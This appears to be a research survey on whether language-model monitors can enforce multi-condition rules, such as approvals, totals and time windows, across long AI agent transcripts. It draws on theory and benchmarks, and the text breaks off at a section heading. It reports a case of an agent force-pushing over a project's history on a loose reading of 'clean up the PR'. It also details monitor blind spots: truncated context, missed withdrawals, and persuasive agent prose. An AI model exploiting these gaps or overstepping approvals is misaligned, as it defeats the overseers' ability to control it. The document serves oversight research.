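# Can language-model monitors reliably enforce multi-condition rules over long agent transcripts?

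## Monitors, transcripts and multi-condition rules

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment system. The model chooses which tools to use, with what inputs and in what order. Agents can work for hours on one task and produce far more activity than a person would want to read. Companies therefore use other language models, called monitors, to read the record of that activity and report whether the agent broke a rule.

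Some rules, such as a ban on deleting the production database, are easy to check because a single line of the transcript shows whether the agent broke them. Multi-condition rules are harder because they depend on several facts, such as who approved a payment, which supplier the approval was for, and whether it was still valid when the payment was made. Those facts may be hundreds of pages apart.

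### What a monitor reads

A transcript is the ordered list of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, also count the user's messages as part of it. A tool call is a structured request, such as the name of a payment function with a supplier and an amount filled in. The tool result is what the tool returns, which may be a confirmation number or three thousand lines of a log file. Many transcripts also contain the agent's reasoning, the working text that a model writes before it acts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, used transcripts that included this reasoning.

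Language models take in text as tokens, chunks that average a little less than an English word. The context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, has grown from 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than a million for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026, according to Plannotator's documentation page *What is context rot*. Transcripts have grown too. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) notes that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used any above 100,000. A very long transcript may now fit into one call to a model, but the model may not use every part of it equally well. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that performance fell as inputs grew, even on deliberately simple tasks.

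The simplest design is the one-pass monitor, a language model that reads the whole transcript and gives a verdict in one call. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) print the full prompt for theirs in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. The prompt calls the model a "temporal rule auditor" and gives it a numbered list of rules in ordinary English and a numbered list of the agent's actions. The model must answer with one line per action, either "compliant" or "violation" plus the number of the broken rule. If an action breaks a rule, the model must still treat it as done when judging later actions.

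Other monitors are prompted to give a score. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), GPT-5-nano receives the operator's rule and the agent's history so far, and returns a number from 0 (not breaking the rule) to 10 (very likely breaking it), with an explanation that refers to specific parts of the history. Someone then has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so it is hard to judge a monitor by its scores without knowing the cut-off. In other designs, the language model only labels events, and a program checks the rule.

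### Reviewing afterwards and blocking beforehand

"Enforcing" a rule can mean finding violations after the work is done, or stopping an action before it runs.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies usually review their own internal agents. A monitor reads transcripts of past actions and escalates suspicious ones, meaning it flags them for human reviewers, who decide what to do. When an OpenAI employee posted *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the company's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had access to everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning. The more severe cases reached a human within 30 minutes, which is fast for a review but much too slow to stop a payment.

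Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can block risky tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges these calls before they run. The monitor first gives a single-token yes-or-no answer, and it reasons at length only if that answer is to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to allow a call, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

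A blocking monitor often reads less of the transcript, so it can miss an approval that a multi-condition rule depends on. The one in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) receives only the task description and at most a fixed number of the most recent records, so it misses any approval given before them. In auto mode as first described, the monitor would have missed an approval that appeared only in a tool result, however recent it was.

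A blocking monitor must also judge each action before later events are known. The rule "every valid invoice must eventually be paid" has no deadline, so it is never broken at any single moment. Alamdari and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated", for when neither is settled yet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a different third verdict, "unknown", if the record behind a proposed action is incomplete. A reviewer with the finished transcript can settle more cases, but by then any violation has already happened.

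Alamdari and colleagues note that any real-time monitor can also audit a finished transcript if it is run on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on to the end. A language model auditing a long transcript this way has to process a lot of text, because each run includes all the earlier steps again.

### What rules can require

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* separates local violations, which can be detected from one proposed call, from cumulative ones, which can be detected only by also looking at earlier events. A transfer to a banned recipient is a local violation. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) imagine a cumulative case in *Compositional Policy Violations*, where a purchasing agent may spend $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 in a day, each within the per-purchase limit, and spends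 $270. A monitor that looks at one purchase at a time will miss this violation, however accurate it is, because no single purchase record contains the day's total.

The table sorts cumulative rules by what a monitor has to work out. Most real rules combine several of these types.

| What the rule involves | Example |
|---|---|
| Several conditions at once | A refund needs a receipt, an open complaint and an amount under $500. |
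| The same entity across records | The approval must be for the same invoice that the agent pays. |
| Order | The agent must run the tests before it deploys the code. |
| Absence of an event | Between a complaint and the lawyer's reply, the agent must not write to the customer. |
| Counts or sums | The agent may reset one account's password at most three times. |
| A time window | A deletion needs a backup less than 24 hours old. |
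| An exception | The agent may not change live data, except to restore a backup during an outage. |

Several of these rule types are much older than AI agents. Analysts of business processes write them in Declare, a language of rule templates. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) lists templates for "A occurs at least *n* times", "A occurs at most *m* times" and "B occurs only if A came before it". An extension of Declare adds facts about who acted. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives the example that only a manager may decide on an application.

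Recent work on agents uses similar building blocks. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formal rules, can refer to the past in three ways: something held at the previous relevant event, happened once before, or has held continuously since an earlier event. Each can have a time window and can be limited to one person, conversation or resource, so that "the previous observation of this order" cannot refer to a different order. Such a limit creates a cross-reference, which is a link between facts in different places that must concern the same person, object or period.

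Cross-references are a known source of monitor errors. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through and found that the monitor had usually identified the danger but accepted an approval that did not cover the action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", and the agent took that as permission to overwrite the project's history with a force-push.

Conditions that require something not to have happened are hard to check for a different reason. A monitor can confirm that an approval exists from a single record, but to confirm that nobody withdrew it, the monitor has to check everything between the approval and the payment. Sums are hard for a similar reason, since missing one payment can change the total.

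Some rules also depend on the meaning of free text, such as whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. Kekatos and colleagues put these rules in a separate class, which a purely structural check cannot handle. Such rules are a large part of the reason to use a language model.

### A running example

Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent this rule: *the agent may pay one supplier more than $10,000 in total within 24 hours only if someone other than the requester has approved that supplier and nobody has withdrawn the approval.* The requester is the person who asked for the payment that brings the total above $10,000. The relevant records are four lines in a transcript of about half a million tokens, most of it unrelated work.

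| Time | Position (tokens) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | 12,000 | Priya approves Northgate as a supplier. |
| Monday 10:00 | 40,000 | At Tom's request, the agent pays Northgate $6,000. |
| Monday 16:30 | 290,000 | Priya withdraws her approval of Northgate. |
| Tuesday 08:20 | 470,000 | At Tom's request, the agent pays Northgate $5,000. |

The second payment violates the rule, but only in combination with the other events. Priya may approve a supplier and may change her mind. Each payment is under $10,000, and a supplier whose payments stay under that limit needs no approval. But the two payments, made 22 hours and 20 minutes apart, total $11,000, and no approval is in effect by Tuesday morning.

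To reach that verdict, a monitor looking at the second payment has to find the first one, check that it went to the same supplier within the 24 hours, and add the amounts. Then it has to find the approval, confirm that it was for Northgate and that Priya and Tom are different people, and search the rest of the transcript for a withdrawal of that approval.

Small changes to the log would turn the violation into compliance. If the agent makes the second payment at 10:30 on Tuesday, the first payment falls outside the window and the agent hasn't broken the rule. It also hasn't broken the rule if Priya's withdrawal was for a supplier called Northfield, or if she approved Northgate again at 08:00. A monitor that flags any payment after a withdrawal would be right about the original log and wrong about all three variants. A fair test therefore needs both violations and compliant transcripts that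 closely resemble them.

The transcript must also contain the facts that the rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues replayed three public collections of agent transcripts and found that the transcripts rarely record approvals and never record timestamps. No language model, program or human reviewer could decide the Northgate case from such a record.

### Counting errors

A monitor can miss a violation or flag something compliant, and a single percentage can't show how often it makes each mistake. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance in tool-using agents, two authors labelled 208 instances in which one of four policies applied, and disagreed on only one instance. They compared a language-model judge with their own labels on the other 207. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations. The remaining counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

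| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Judge: violation** | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| **Judge: no violation** | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| **Total** | 42 | 165 | 207 |

Five measures can be computed from such a table. Each case here is a single policy instance, but the same definitions apply to transcripts when each transcript has one verdict.

- Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags: 38 of 42, or 90%. Papers often give the remainder, here 10%, as the miss rate or false-negative rate.
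- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of compliant cases that the monitor flags: 121 of 165, or 73%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that contain a real violation: 38 of 159, or 24%. It falls when violations are rarer, even if the monitor is no worse.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and comes to 0.38.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of compliant cases that the monitor passes: (90% + 27%) ÷ 2, or 59%. Random guessing scores 50%.

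This judge has high recall, but its verdicts match the humans' in 40% of the 207 cases. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 80% on this measure, plain accuracy, and catch no violations, so balanced accuracy is the better summary when most cases are compliant.

Alamdari and colleagues count a correct finding of either compliance or violation as a success, so their F1 scores are not comparable with the one above.

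Monitors that catch more violations usually raise more false alarms too. The quick filter in auto mode wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 taken from real sessions. Adding a second, slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the missed actions could do.

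Error rates also depend on the test conditions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, and this drop could not be predicted from their short-transcript scores. The type of rule matters as much as transcript length. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for paid human testers, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. But each of those commands was clearly dangerous on its own, so the result is good evidence about local violations and very little evidence about Northgate.

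A claim that a monitor is reliable therefore needs to specify error rates, transcript length and type of rule. For example, a monitor might achieve 95% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on transcripts of 500,000 tokens, for rules that combine a 24-hour total with a second person's approval.

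## What theory predicts about checking several conditions at once

Probability theory shows how small recognition errors add up to wrong verdicts. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Computer scientists have proved results about which rules a transformer can apply in principle, and which it can learn to apply to inputs longer than those in its training data.

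### How errors compound over conditions

Suppose a violation depends on k facts and a monitor recognises each with probability r. If the monitor must get every fact right and its errors are independent, its recall is rᵏ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula for reasoning steps, where N independent steps that each fail with probability ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. A monitor that recognises 95% of individual facts would catch 77% of violations that need five facts and 60% of those that need ten. To reach 95% recall on ten-fact violations, it would have to recognise each fact about 99.5% of the time.

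Errors are rarely independent, because one confusing log can cause several mistakes. In the table, the average recognition rate stays at 95% and only the distribution of errors across transcripts changes. In the "mixed difficulty" column, the monitor recognises every fact in half the transcripts and 90% of facts in the other half.

| Facts needed | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Mixed difficulty | Errors always coincide |
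|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 95% |

So a 95% score on single facts is compatible with a recall anywhere from 50% to 95% on a ten-fact rule.

The recognition rate may also change as the task grows. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long, repetitive prediction tasks. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short sequences, but on longer ones it fell to zero faster than independent errors would predict, which suggests that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors concentrate on a few decisive tokens, so accuracy can fall much more slowly than the formula implies. Both papers study text that a model writes, so they apply most directly to monitors that write out their reasoning.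 Because accuracy could fall faster or more slowly than the formula implies, measuring recall on whole rules is safer than calculating it from single facts.

The formula also assumes that any missed fact hides the violation, which is often false. In the Northgate example, a monitor that overlooks the first payment counts only $5,000 and misses the violation. It also misses the violation if it finds Priya's approval but overlooks her withdrawal of it. But if it overlooks the approval, it still flags the payment, for the wrong reason. Suppose the monitor recognises each of the three records independently 95% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Its recall is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.05), or 90%, compared with 86% from the simple formula.

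When a transcript is compliant, overlooking an approval can cause a false alarm. In the variant where Priya approves Northgate again at 08:00, a monitor that misses the new approval will usually report a violation. Under the same assumptions, this happens in about 4.5% of such transcripts.

### How false alarms accumulate over steps

A blocking monitor gives a verdict at every step, so even a very low false-alarm rate adds up. At 0.1% per step, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the monitor would need a rate of at most about one false alarm in 100,000 steps. At the 0.4% rate of auto mode's two-stage check, the chance reaches 63% after about 250 calls.

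If false alarms cluster in a few unusual sessions, fewer sessions contain one. Human reviewers still get the same number of false alarms on average, one per 1,000 steps at a 0.1% rate.

### Matching pairs and triples

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention units compare the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions, then mix in information from those that match best. Each comparison involves only two positions, but a rule may depend on three.

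Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied this with two artificial tasks in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. The input is a list of N whole numbers between 1 and M. In the pair task, the network must mark each number whose sum with some number in the list is a multiple of M. In the triple task, it must mark each number whose sum with two others in the list is a multiple of M.

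A single attention unit with three-dimensional vectors is enough for pairs at any input length. The theorem holds when M grows no faster than a fixed power of N and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of M.

For triples, a single layer must grow almost in proportion to the input. Let the layer have H attention units, each using m-dimensional vectors with p bits of precision per number. There is a constant c such that, for all sufficiently large N and any M of at least N + 1, no such layer can solve every input if m × p × H is at most cN / log log N. This holds even if the network can do unlimited computation on each number separately.

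In the proof, two people each hold part of the input. If a small layer could solve the triple task, they could use it to determine whether two sets overlap while exchanging fewer bits than that problem is known to require.

This result is weak evidence that monitors will fail on multi-condition rules. It covers one layer, while large language models have dozens, and Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that deeper transformers face a similar limit. Most company rules also provide better clues than the triple task. A real equivalent of that task would be to find three payments related only in that their amounts add up to a certain total. The Northgate records, however, all name the supplier, so a network can link them in pairs.

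Such clues provably help. If two of the three numbers are always next to each other, two layers with three-dimensional vectors are enough. For a transcript, this suggests writing the approval's reference number into the payment record, so that the monitor has one fewer link to find.

### Transformers and temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Alamdari and colleagues use a version called linear temporal logic to express rules like "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". The operator "since" is the most useful for judging the latest event by what came before it. For example, an approval is in force if nobody has withdrawn it since it was given.

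Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that an idealised transformer can recognise exactly the patterns that linear temporal logic can express. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each attention unit puts all its weight on one position (hard attention).
- Each position can use information only from positions on one side of it, excluding itself (strict masking).
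- The network receives no separate information about where each event stands in the sequence.
- The events come from a fixed, finite list.

They also showed that greater depth always adds power: for every number of layers, some pattern needs one layer more.

Real language models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions, so the theorem does not cover them. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) replaces hard attention with soft attention and gives every number a fixed precision. It keeps strict masking and again leaves out position information. Under these assumptions, a transformer can express only rules built from "at some earlier point", "and", "or" and "not", so the "since" operator is no longer available in general.

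Equivalently, a rule is in the class if a simple state machine can track it without ever returning to a state it has left. A rule that allows one approval and at most one withdrawal is in the class, because the machine moves from "none" to "approved" to "withdrawn" and stays there. If Priya can withdraw and renew her approval any number of times, the machine keeps returning to "approved", so the rule is not in the class.

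Li and Cotterell trained small transformers on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The best runs scored 100% on each of the five patterns inside the class and between 52% and 90% on the seven outside it. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, reached 100% on all twelve.

Plain temporal logic cannot express some rules. It is built from yes-or-no facts, so it has no variables for supplier names or amounts, no clock and no addition. It can express a small fixed limit, such as at most three password resets, by stating that there has not been a reset followed at later points by a second, a third and a fourth. It cannot compare two counts that may grow without limit, as in "never issue more refunds than there were purchases". It also cannot express whether a count is odd or even, which is needed for a rule that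 every second refund gets a manual check. Northgate's 24-hour total needs either a richer logic or a separate calculation.

Transformers may still be able to add. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys models whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length. Without written-out reasoning, these models can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates. That class includes counting and averaging. What a transformer can compute in theory therefore depends heavily on the assumed precision and type of attention.

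### From short training examples to long transcripts

A rule is expressible if some setting of the network's weights applies it correctly, but training may never find that setting. It may instead produce a shortcut that works at the lengths in the training data and fails on longer inputs. Research on length generalisation is about when a network trained on short inputs will also be right on long ones.

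*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about an idealised learner. This learner chooses a transformer that is right on every input up to half the maximum length, and it prefers simple solutions that use position the same way throughout the text. If the task has a program in C-RASP, a small language for counting earlier events and comparing the counts, the learner gets all inputs up to the full length right once the training length passes some threshold, which the theorem does not specify.

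C-RASP can express a check of which of two events occurred more often. It cannot express whether a count is odd or even, or whether the last relevant event was of a certain kind when any amount of irrelevant material may follow it. A monitor needs this last check to tell whether the latest approval is still in force when approvals can be withdrawn and renewed. Yang and colleagues' hard-attention transformers can express this rule, but the length guarantee does not cover it. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. The transformers failed on this pattern but succeeded on the 13 of 17 simple patterns that have a C-RASP program.

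*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same divide with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest theoretical work to log checking. It examines whether a transformer can learn to check that every action in a list was allowed when it happened and that the list reaches its goal. It proves that a transformer can learn this for long lists if every action actually changes each fact it is supposed to change, because the network can then count how often a fact was switched on and off. The guarantee extends to lists that mention more objects than the training data did, as a company's log might when it adds new suppliers.

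The counting method fails if the log contains redundant actions. Suppose Priya approves Northgate twice and then withdraws her approval once. Two approvals minus one withdrawal leaves a count of one, although no approval is in force. The network instead has to find the last event that changed the approval's status.

Sarrof and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on lists of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on lists of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every action changed the state, but fell as the lists grew longer when some actions could be redundant. The networks did no better than chance when an action's effect depended on the current state, as with a switch that turns a light on if it is off and off if it is on. Rewriting this problem with separate actions for each case restored accuracy. A company could similarly have its approval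 system reject a second approval while the first is still in force.

### What written-out reasoning adds

A monitor can also write intermediate steps before its verdict. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the monitor can keep a running record instead of working everything out in one pass.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can track any pattern that a machine with fixed memory can, such as odd-or-even counts or approvals that come and go, if it takes as many reasoning steps as there are input tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little power. For a transcript of 500,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 19. The theorems ignore constant factors, so they don't give the exact number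 of steps a monitor needs, but they suggest that keeping a running record throughout the transcript helps more than writing a few sentences of justification at the end.

These results again concern what a transformer can do, and learning to do it is harder. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that with a fixed vocabulary, the length guarantee never extends beyond TC⁰, even with written-out reasoning. The two difficult operations are copying long text that contains repetitions and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times.

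As a remedy, Kraus and colleagues propose giving each item a unique marker and recording every change with its old and new value. They tested the second part on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models read code that repeatedly assigned values to variables and had to give the final values without any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the code listed each change, such as "1 -> 0". A transcript could similarly record "Northgate: approved -> withdrawn". They did not test any frontier model, and these three are small or old by late-2026 standards.

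### Predictions for deployed monitors

The theory cannot give an error rate for a deployed monitor. A proof that a network cannot apply a rule means that the network fails on at least one input, but it may still be right on nearly all the others. In a separate test, Li and Cotterell had a transformer predict which symbols could come next in a pattern outside the class it can recognize in theory. In its best run, it was right 98.3% of the time.

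The theory also cannot predict the length at which a monitor will start to fail. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive theory of length generalisation, but notes that it does not specify how many training examples are needed or how long they must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a finite training length, but only for a restricted class of C-RASP programs. Most of the experiments also trained small networks from scratch on one artificial task, whereas large language models have learned from vast amounts of varied text.

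Most of these theorems also assume that every event is already correctly labelled, for example as "approval" or "withdrawal". A real monitor must first recognise that "fine, go ahead with them" in an email is an approval of Northgate. The theorems leave out recognition errors, which are the ones that compound over conditions and steps.

The theory is more useful for predicting which rules will be hardest. For the same transcript length and number of relevant records, a monitor should do worse when an approval changes status repeatedly than when it changes once. It should also do worse when the log contains redundant approvals, and better when each record states the old and new status. A developer can test these predictions by varying one feature at a time. If accuracy falls only when the developer adds unrelated text, the monitor is more likely to be having trouble finding the relevant records.

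## What long-context benchmarks show about finding and combining facts

Long-context benchmarks are standard tests of how well a model uses a long input. In most, the model reads a long text containing a few relevant facts and answers a question that depends on them. These benchmarks don't test rule enforcement, but a monitor needs the same skills: picking the right record out of many similar ones, linking it to others, and counting without leaving anything out.

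### How the tests are built

The simplest test plants one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack", and asks for the fact in that sentence. Gregory Kamradt published the best-known version in 2023, using Paul Graham's essays as the haystack. Because the question and the needle share words, a model can find the answer by matching them. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this test largely saturated, meaning that recent models score too high for it to distinguish them.

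Harder tests plant several needles. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the text is a conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for nearly the same thing. The model must reproduce the reply to one particular request, such as the third, so it has to tell the requests apart and keep track of their order. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, treats the second version of MRCR as the main test for comparing models. Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a text, and the model must report them all. Some of the texts give a wrong number and later correct it, in which case the model must report only the corrected number.

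A model can't find the needle by matching words if the needle and the question have none in common. In one example from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues note that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge like this, so the benchmark tests knowledge as well as search. Xu and colleagues built a similar test that needs only knowledge of everyday categories, such as connecting a mention of salmon in the text to a question about who likes fish.

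Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts, each leading to the next. GraphWalks tests an abstract version of this by giving the model a long list of links between random codes. In the breadth-first search task, the model starts from one code and follows the links outward, step by step. In the "parents" task, it must list every code that links directly to a given one.

Some questions depend on the whole input. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model must say which of several basketball players was youngest when he first won a championship. The documents don't give these ages, so the model has to work out each one from separate facts. It then has to compare them all, and overlooking one player can make the answer wrong.

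RULER, published in 2024, combined most of these designs in 13 tasks. Eight are needle searches, two require finding the most frequent words, two are multi-hop questions, and one requires tracking a variable's value. Its texts are synthetic, so testers can lengthen them as context windows grow. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) ran RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens.

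### What three studies from 2025 found

Newer models have replaced all the models in these three studies, so the results are more useful for learning what makes a long input hard than for estimating the error rates of current monitors.

Longer tests are often harder for reasons other than length. In GraphWalks, for example, a longer input contains a larger network to search. Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma avoided this problem by keeping the question and the needle fixed and adding only surrounding text. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The needle's position made no notable difference.

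They also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The needle was the best writing tip the author got from a college classmate. The distractors included tips from a professor and a high-school classmate, and a tip the author no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Agents' transcripts are full of such near-matches. In the Northgate case, the transcript might include an approval of Northfield, and it would include the approval that Priya later withdrew.

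When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A monitor that failed to find an approval could raise a false alarm, while one that mistook Northfield's approval for Northgate's would miss a violation.

The kind of added text also affects accuracy. Hong and colleagues cite results from Latent List, a test in which the model works out the effect of a fixed number of operations on a list. Adding operations that cancelled each other out lowered accuracy more than adding print commands, which leave the list unchanged. This fits the theoretical prediction that monitors have more trouble with approvals that are repeatedly granted and withdrawn than with the same number of tokens of unrelated work.

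LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, is closer to a monitor's task. Hong and colleagues asked models 306 of its questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant 300 or so. All the models did better on the short version. Reasoning before answering improved results on both versions, but the models still did better on the short one. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning, wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. A monitor that made this mistake about two payments couldn't tell whether they fell within 24 hours of each other.

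Some benchmark scores are too high because the model already knows the answer. Wang (2025), in *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three smaller open models on questions that draw on several documents. Accuracy barely fell with length. Wang then kept only the questions that a model got right with the documents and wrong without them, and accuracy fell clearly with length for all six models. The filtered result is more relevant to monitoring, because a model can't already know facts specific to a transcript, such as who approved a supplier last Monday.

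Wang also looked for the cause of the decline. In texts of 10,000 tokens, neither the position of the two relevant documents nor the distance between them made a consistent difference. If the same is true of much longer texts, the 430,000 tokens between Northgate's two payments matter less than the total amount of text. With longer inputs, the models wrote less before answering, and their accuracy fell too. This is a correlation in two models, so the shorter reasoning could be a result of the difficulty rather than the cause of the decline. But making a model repeatedly retrieve facts, reason and check did raise accuracy, up to about the third round.

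*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of facts and the length of the text separately. GPT-4o wrote 4,000 questions about 83 novels, basing each question on one to four passages. Seven models answered them from long excerpts: o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Passages needed | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
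|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 68.9% |

The test included only questions that all seven models had answered correctly from the relevant passages alone, so the surrounding text accounts for nearly all the errors. Going from one passage to four lowered scores by about 13 points, while doubling the length lowered them by about 5.

Even so, accuracy fell much less than it would have if errors were independent. In that case, an 81.7% chance of getting each fact right at 128,000 tokens would mean answering 45% of four-fact questions correctly, but the models averaged 69%. Either their mistakes tended to coincide, or they could often answer without every passage. The second explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap, because human checkers judged that about 95% of the questions needed exactly the stated number of steps.

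### Scores in late 2026

Finding planted text in a very long input is now close to solved for at least one model. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on MRCR with eight needles at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 91.5% and 73.8% at those lengths. These are each model's best scores at any reasoning setting, so a monitor run at a cheaper setting may do worse. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

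Several models from earlier in 2026 did far worse at full length. CodingFleet, a company blog, lists MRCR scores at one million tokens of 74.0% for GPT-5.5, 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 84.9% at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, so its score at that length was a poor guide to its score at one million. A decline can also go unmeasured when a model's context window is short. GPT-5.2 accepted only 256,000 tokens, and *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that the drop beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a larger window.

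Scores on GraphWalks are lower. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives Claude Mythos 5 an F1 of 91.1 out of 100 on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task at one million tokens, so finding every direct link in a huge list seems much easier than following links over several steps.

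Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 leave out MRCR and GraphWalks. Their only test under "long context" is ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, in runs of up to one million tokens. The score depends heavily on programming skill, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can check approvals.

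AA-LCR, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports, legal texts and surveys. The sets average about 100,000 tokens. When Belcak and colleagues gave the models all the documents at once, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 18% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 8.5% on MRCR, at several times the length. The reasoning settings may have differed, but the comparison suggests that combining evidence from real documents is still harder than finding a planted passage.

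Small models score much lower on AA-LCR, which matters because companies often want a cheap model to read every transcript. Xu and colleagues measured 35% for Qwen3-4B and 49% for Qwen3-30B. Training on about 14,000 long-context examples raised these scores to 46% and 56%.

Average scores can also hide errors that matter for sums, because a monitor that adds up a supplier's payments needs every payment. On Counting-Stars, Opus 4.5 averaged 98.5% but got the complete answer right in only 65.1% of cases, close to the 62% expected if errors were independent across 32 numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.3% and got the complete answer right in 76.6% of cases.

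### Reading only selected parts

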